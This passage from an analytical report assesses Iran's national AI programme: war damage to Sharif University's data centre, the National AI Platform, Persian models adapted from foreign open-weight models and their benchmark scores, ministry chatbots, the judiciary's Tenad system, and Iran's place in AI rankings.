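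Shutdowns like this hurt AI developers in particular, because developers download open models, software and data from abroad. Part AI, one of the better-known Iranian developers, builds on models from Meta and Google, according to Recorded Future. *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* describes the toll of an Iranian blackout on the wider economy as significant. Aryan Eqbal, a network researcher quoted there, argues that advocates of tighter control want to copy China's restrictions, but that Iran lacks the economy that lets China absorb the economic damage.

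The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, did far more physical damage. US strikes hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). On 6 April an airstrike hit the information and communication technology centre at Sharif University. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed the United States and Israel and reported the loss of servers, critical digital infrastructure and research data collected over decades. A professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026).

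The university's letter does not mention the National AI Platform, but The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) says the data centre supported the platform. Hearst (2026), writing for Middle East Eye, adds that the damaged buildings included those of an AI centre. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions, and Sharif's missile research may explain why the university was a target. The professor called Sharif a purely academic institution.

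It is unclear how many of the programme's GPUs were in the building. The pilot was at Pardis, a separate site, so some of the farm may well have survived. But Sharif was the platform's main developer, and the vice presidency had planned to put its first farm at a university, so the loss could be large. Afshin made his claim of stronger computing infrastructure ten weeks after the strike, and the Press TV story does not mention damage or repairs.

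Any replacement hardware would also be at risk. Small Wars Journal reports that Iran itself struck AI infrastructure in the Gulf states during the war. In early December 2026, with the fighting paused, Iran's security chief threatened to hit AI data centres if the war with the United States resumed (Warwick, 2026, *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*). Iran could reduce the danger by spreading its GPUs over several sites, but training a large model works best with all the chips in one place.

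## What has been built, and do the official claims of progress hold up?

By December 2026 Iran had a prototype of a national AI platform, several Persian language models adapted from foreign ones, early chatbots for ministers and a system that analyses court rulings. The best-known Persian models score well below foreign models of similar size. Iran probably does rank fairly high in AI research, as officials claim, but this is weak evidence that the programme has worked, because the rankings are based mostly on the number of papers, some of which predate the programme.

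### The National AI Platform

On 15 March 2025 the Vice Presidency for Science presented the first version of the platform, which a team at Sharif University of Technology had started the previous autumn. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) lists its layers as GPU processing, large language and multimodal models, "intelligent agents" (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) and applications for particular industries. Companies and universities could then use shared computing power and ready-made models instead of building everything themselves.

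Private contractors work on parts of it. Filterwatch names five: Adin builds the data layer, Targoman handles commercialisation, Damatech is developing a language model for industry, Avir AI extracts information from scanned documents, and Matin Zhinou works on face and licence-plate recognition. At the launch Afshin spoke of 38 participating companies, but in August he put the number at about 12.

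The developers designed the platform to keep working when Iran is cut off from the global internet. Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the Sharif institute behind it, said it uses no foreign company's API (a connection to a service that runs on someone else's computers) and relies on the national network. This is useful in a country with frequent shutdowns, but it could also make them easier for the government to impose, since businesses on the platform would lose less.

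The website went offline within hours of the launch, according to Farhikhtegan, a newspaper owned by Islamic Azad University, which collected complaints about it in April 2025. Mohammad Mohammadzadeh-Ziabari, deputy chair of the AI commission in Iran's computer trade guild, said that a Sharif professor eventually gave the guild a link, which led to a simple web page where nothing worked. The Sharif team then changed the page and explained that it was only for information. Arash Abbasi, whom the newspaper identifies as a former deputy at the National AI Organization, complained that the public had seen only a screenshot. He suspected that the team had connected a few open-source modules and called them a national platform. Given Abbasi's former post, the organization apparently had at least one official of its own besides Aref and Afshin.

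The guild represents companies that wanted the work, and Abbasi came from an organization that was losing out to Afshin's office, so their argument that a university should not build an industrial product is partly a dispute over contracts. But Abbasi also asked what the platform offers that free foreign models do not, such as better Persian or cheap computing for students, and nobody could answer that without access to the platform.

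The vice presidency promised three months of tests, an alpha version of the platform in early summer 2025, a public version by September and the final one by March 2026. In August 2025 Afshin still said his office was pursuing the platform. No report of a public or final release has been found, though an unpublicized launch is possible. The second war began three weeks before the final deadline, and the airstrike on Sharif followed in April. The best evidence that anyone has used the platform is Afshin's remark in spring 2025 that some universities and companies had connected to it.

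### Which models are Iranian?

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine which word comes next. Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights and adjust them over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Some companies publish their finished weights, and anyone can download such an "open-weight" model, run it on their own computers and train it a little further. Developers have made most of the known Persian models by training open-weight models further.

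*TARAZ* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge with short written answers, compares six Persian models with foreign ones. All six are adaptations:

| Persian model | Foreign model underneath | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Dorna (Part AI) | Meta's Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Training on Persian instructions |
| PersianMind | Meta's Llama 2, 7 billion | 10,000 new Persian tokens, then training on 2 billion tokens of text |
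| PersianLLaMA | Meta's Llama 2, 13 billion | Small added components ("adapters") |
| AVA-LLAMA | Meta's Llama 3, 8 billion | Training of a small part of the model |
| Maral | Mistral's 7-billion model | Training on machine-translated instructions |
| ParsT5 | Google's T5 | Training on 35 gigabytes of Persian text |

Adding Persian tokens helps because a model built mainly for English splits Persian words into many small fragments, which slows it down and wastes its capacity. Adapters save even more work. In the common LoRA method, developers leave a large table of weights *W* unchanged, train two thin tables, *A* and *B*, and add their product to get *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 weights together, less than 1% as many.

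Training a model from scratch takes far more computation than adapting an existing one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight per token. Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the 8-billion-weight version took about 7 × 10²³ calculations. PersianMind's 2 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10¹⁹, less than 1/8,000 as many. A farm of 1,200 H100-class GPUs, if Iran has one, could in principle train a small model from scratch within a couple of months. The training would also require trillions of tokens of good text, and far less of that exists in Persian than in English.

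Farhikhtegan reports that the platform runs on open-source models, and Rabiei presented the option of adding new ones, such as China's DeepSeek, as a feature. The team processed 390 million tokens for the project, which is far too little to train a competitive model from scratch and about a fifth of what PersianMind's developers used just to adapt Llama 2. Afshin implicitly confirmed this at the launch by announcing that work on a fully Iranian language model would begin that day.

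Adapting foreign models is a sensible choice for a country with few GPUs. Afshin said at the launch that sanctions came too late because Iran already had the technology. He had a point, since nobody can take back weights that Iranians have downloaded. But Iran depends on foreign companies to keep publishing better models. The Persian models in the table also handle only text, whereas the National AI Document calls for large domestic multimodal models.

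### How the Persian models score

The case for domestic models is that foreign ones know too little about Iran. Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, SeifKashani and colleagues argue in *Matina* that existing models often represent Persian language and culture poorly. To correct this, they built Persian datasets and a model with several LoRA adapters. But foreign models usually score higher than domestic ones on Persian benchmarks, where domestic models should have an advantage.

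*MELAC* (2025), a benchmark of Persian language and culture, gives the clearest comparison. These are each model's averages over thirteen scores, out of 100:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 65.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights (Google) | 62.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion (Google) | 58.6 |
| Dorna 2, 8 billion (Part AI) | 48.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion (Google) | 47.4 |
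| Dorna, 8 billion (Part AI) | 46.2 |
| PersianMind, 7 billion | 36.6 |

GPT-4o is presumably much larger than Dorna 2, so the gap between them is no surprise. Gemma 2 is a fairer comparison because it is about the same size as Dorna 2. Google did not build it specially for Persian, yet it scores almost ten points higher. Dorna 2 only just beats a Gemma model half its size. The first Dorna did beat GPT-4o on one of the thirteen scores, by 64.9 to 55.3. PersianMind's average includes a zero that may reflect answers in the wrong format, but without it the average would still be only about 40.

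Dorna 2 does better against other Persian models, leading those that *Persian-Phi* (2025) compares on the Open Persian LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The Persian-Phi model, adapted from a small Microsoft model trained only on English, reached about 80% of Dorna 2's overall score with half as many weights. PersianMind scored lower on all five tests than a Google model less than half its size. One of the leaderboard's tests is named after Part AI, Dorna's developer, so Dorna 2's lead there deserves some caution.

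Persian questions can be hard for foreign models too. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025) tested Dorna, PersianMind and the much larger Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, on 4,000 multiple-choice and written-answer questions on subjects such as medicine, law, religion and ethics. On average, the three models answered fewer than half of the questions fully correctly, so there is room for a good Persian model. But OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-4o, and an Iranian developer who catches up with GPT-4o will still be years behind.

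### Chatbots for ministers

On 16 August 2025, six universities showed early versions of AI assistants for government ministries, Farhikhtegan reported the next day. Fourteen universities were taking part, and by Afshin's figures the assistants for all thirteen ministries and agencies would cost roughly $2 million.

The energy ministry's assistant, Tusa, comes from K. N. Toosi University of Technology. It is a legal search tool that holds 800 laws and 10,000 documents. A minister can type a question in everyday Persian or English and get an answer drawn from them, which saves officials from searching through thousands of pages. Afshin told the developers that Tusa should also respond to current figures on electricity production and consumption, and use weather forecasts to warn of water shortages.

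Among the other assistants, the economy ministry's covers 1,196 documents on the stock exchange and runs on a model with 7 billion parameters. The industry ministry's version made users pick a law before they could ask about it, so it was of little use to people who didn't know which law applied. Its answers also sounded foreign, and Afshin reminded the university that the assistants were supposed to use domestic models.

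Afshin said that about 70% of the universities used domestic language models. That figure probably includes adapted foreign models, since nearly all known Persian models are adaptations. He also admitted that the assistants were partly a pretext for the main aim, which was to build up research groups at universities. Judged by that aim, the project may be worth the money. The aim also partly explains why he chose universities over companies. Another reason is that ministries share data more readily with another state institution.

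The plan had four phases: loading the laws, adding the ministries' daily data, making forecasts, and finally supporting decisions, with checks on accuracy, by March 2026. In August the project was still in the first phase and two months late. Afshin blamed the delay on the twelve-day war.

### Tenad and the argument about state control

The judiciary has far more data than the ministries. Its Tenad system, named for the analysis and review of court decisions, draws on more than 110 million rulings. Filterwatch reports that it is meant to help judges find conflicting rulings. The Supreme Court also evaluates lower courts by how "strong" their rulings are.

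Filterwatch argues that Iran's use of AI for state control is advancing quickly, while commercial use lacks money. It warns that training Tenad on old rulings will reproduce the biases of a court system with documented failures of due process. If the rulings labelled "strong" turn out to be the harsh ones, judges will feel pressure to pass harsher sentences. The judiciary's reform plan calls for removing human intervention from steps such as referring cases to experts. Yet Article 167 of the constitution requires judges to consult Islamic sources and fatwas where the law is silent, which takes human judgement.

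Officials defend these systems as efficient. The judiciary says that finding a convict's assets now takes about four minutes, that more than 85% of prisoners attend hearings electronically, and that the courts issued nearly 2.7 million criminal-record certificates in ten months, mostly automatically. If the figures are right, these are real conveniences. But they require only linked databases and video calls, so they are poor evidence that the judiciary is advanced in AI.

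Filterwatch's argument has the same weakness, since it treats much of this digitisation as progress in AI. The concern about bias is reasonable, but so far it is a prediction, because Filterwatch gives no example of Tenad changing a court sentence. A tool that finds conflicting rulings could even expose arbitrary judges, depending on which ruling the court then treats as correct.

The commercial side of the argument is better supported. Filterwatch counts 452 AI companies in Iran out of some 70,000 worldwide, and puts growth at 3–4% a year, compared with more than 20% globally. Iran has about 1.1% of the world's people but only 0.6% of its AI companies. AI has some industrial uses in Iran, such as at an oil well and a power plant that Afshin holds up as models, but they are in sectors the state dominates.

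Surveillance may be the state's most advanced use of AI. Iran International cites a European Union report that describes facial recognition at protests and automated accounts that spread pro-government messages. Filterwatch fears that data collected for public services will also be used for surveillance, and one of the platform's contractors makes facial recognition technology. The state also has reasons to move faster than companies, because it owns the data and does not need to make a profit. Security remains a priority for the supreme leader, who called in October 2026 for more use of AI to strengthen it, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026).

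### What the rankings measure

In June 2026 Afshin claimed that Iran ranks among the top 12 to 14 countries in AI knowledge creation, according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). It is unclear which index he used, but "knowledge creation" most likely refers to published research. The rank is plausible because Iran's 3.2% share of high-impact papers in Sharif's Iran AI Index fits a place in the teens. In August 2025 Afshin had put Iran 14th to 16th in AI science, so after years of relative decline it may have gained about two places in ten months. Outsiders cannot confirm that gain without knowing the index.

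**Iran rose from 33rd to 30th in the Nature Index.** The index counts papers in selected leading science journals and credits each country according to its share of the authors. It covers fields such as chemistry and physics, whereas AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. According to Iran Daily, Afshin himself linked the rise to scientific output in general. Farhikhtegan dates the improvement to between 2023 and 2024, when the programme had barely begun. Research takes months or years to reach a journal, so the programme can have had almost no effect on the ranking.

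Iran Daily reports that Iran ranks 14th to 17th in the region, sometimes ahead of Turkey and Saudi Arabia and sometimes behind them. The Middle East has only about 17 countries, so a regional rank that low would put Iran near or at the bottom. The figure is almost certainly a world rank that a reporter or translator mislabelled. Afshin gave nearly the same numbers for Iran's world position in AI science that month, possibly on the same day.

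**Iran rose from 94th in 2023 to 91st in 2024 in the Government AI Readiness Index.** The index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses a government's policies, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, which is closer to what the programme is supposed to improve. Farhikhtegan gives the 2024 rank as 91st of 188 countries, while Recorded Future gives it as 91st of 193. If 193 was the total for 2023 and 188 the total for 2024, Iran barely moved, from 49% of the way down the list to 48%.

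Officials also claim that Iran ranks sixth in the world in machine learning and first among Islamic countries. The second ranking is hard to reconcile with Sharif's finding that Saudi Arabia overtook Iran in AI research in 2022, since machine learning is the main branch of modern AI.

In August 2025 Afshin ranked Iran 70th to 75th in the practical use of AI, which is his least flattering figure and probably his most informative. He said his office had about 30 contracts with companies to bring that rank closer to the country's scientific rank. His figure is consistent with Sharif's low estimate of AI use among Iranian businesses. Iran can reasonably claim to be near the top ten in the number of AI papers, but it is far from the top ten in using AI or building models.

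### The exhibition and the research bill

The Vice Presidency for Science displayed its results at a national exhibition of AI achievements in Tehran, which had opened by 30 November 2026. Sputnik Iran, the Persian service of a Russian state news agency, reported that the exhibition aimed to show how domestic advances help Iran overcome sanctions. Pezeshkian visited on 2 December and viewed AI applications in various fields. *Irán apuesta por aplicar la IA para impulsar la productividad* (2026), from Iran's Spanish-language state broadcaster HispanTV, quotes him as saying that the country's affairs must not remain "words and theory" and that it was time to put them into practice. He also told officials to learn about the latest advances in AI, which he hoped would raise productivity and product quality.

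Presidents often talk this way at exhibitions, so his remarks need not be a criticism of Afshin. But more than two years after the strategy came out, he was calling for practical use to begin. Sharif's AI work has at least continued since the airstrike. Days before the visit, HispanTV reported that the university had set up an AI centre to reduce energy use in industry.

Research, the strongest part of Iran's record, may soon become harder. In September 2026 parliament approved a bill that would require the Ministry of Intelligence to approve foreign universities for contracts, scholarships and scientific events, according to Times Higher Education's *Iran poised to criminalise unapproved academic collaborations* (2026). The bill would make it a crime to write a paper with a foreign colleague without permission, and academics could go to prison for up to 30 years for unapproved contact. It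 was not yet law, because parliament had sent some articles back to committee and the Guardian Council still had to review it. Alireza Qaiumzadeh, an Iranian physicist in Norway, hoped that resistance from officials and academics would stop it.

The bill would seriously harm AI researchers, because they work mostly with Western partners, the ones the ministry is least likely to approve. Negar Partow, a scholar at Indiana University, said that foreign co-authors had helped raise Iranian researchers' international profile. Fewer joint papers would probably mean fewer high-impact papers, and Iran could fall in the research rankings that Afshin cites. The bill could also drive more researchers to emigrate, as Iranian scholars have warned. In August 2025 Afshin had announced free AI courses for about two million students, partly to persuade talented people to stay.
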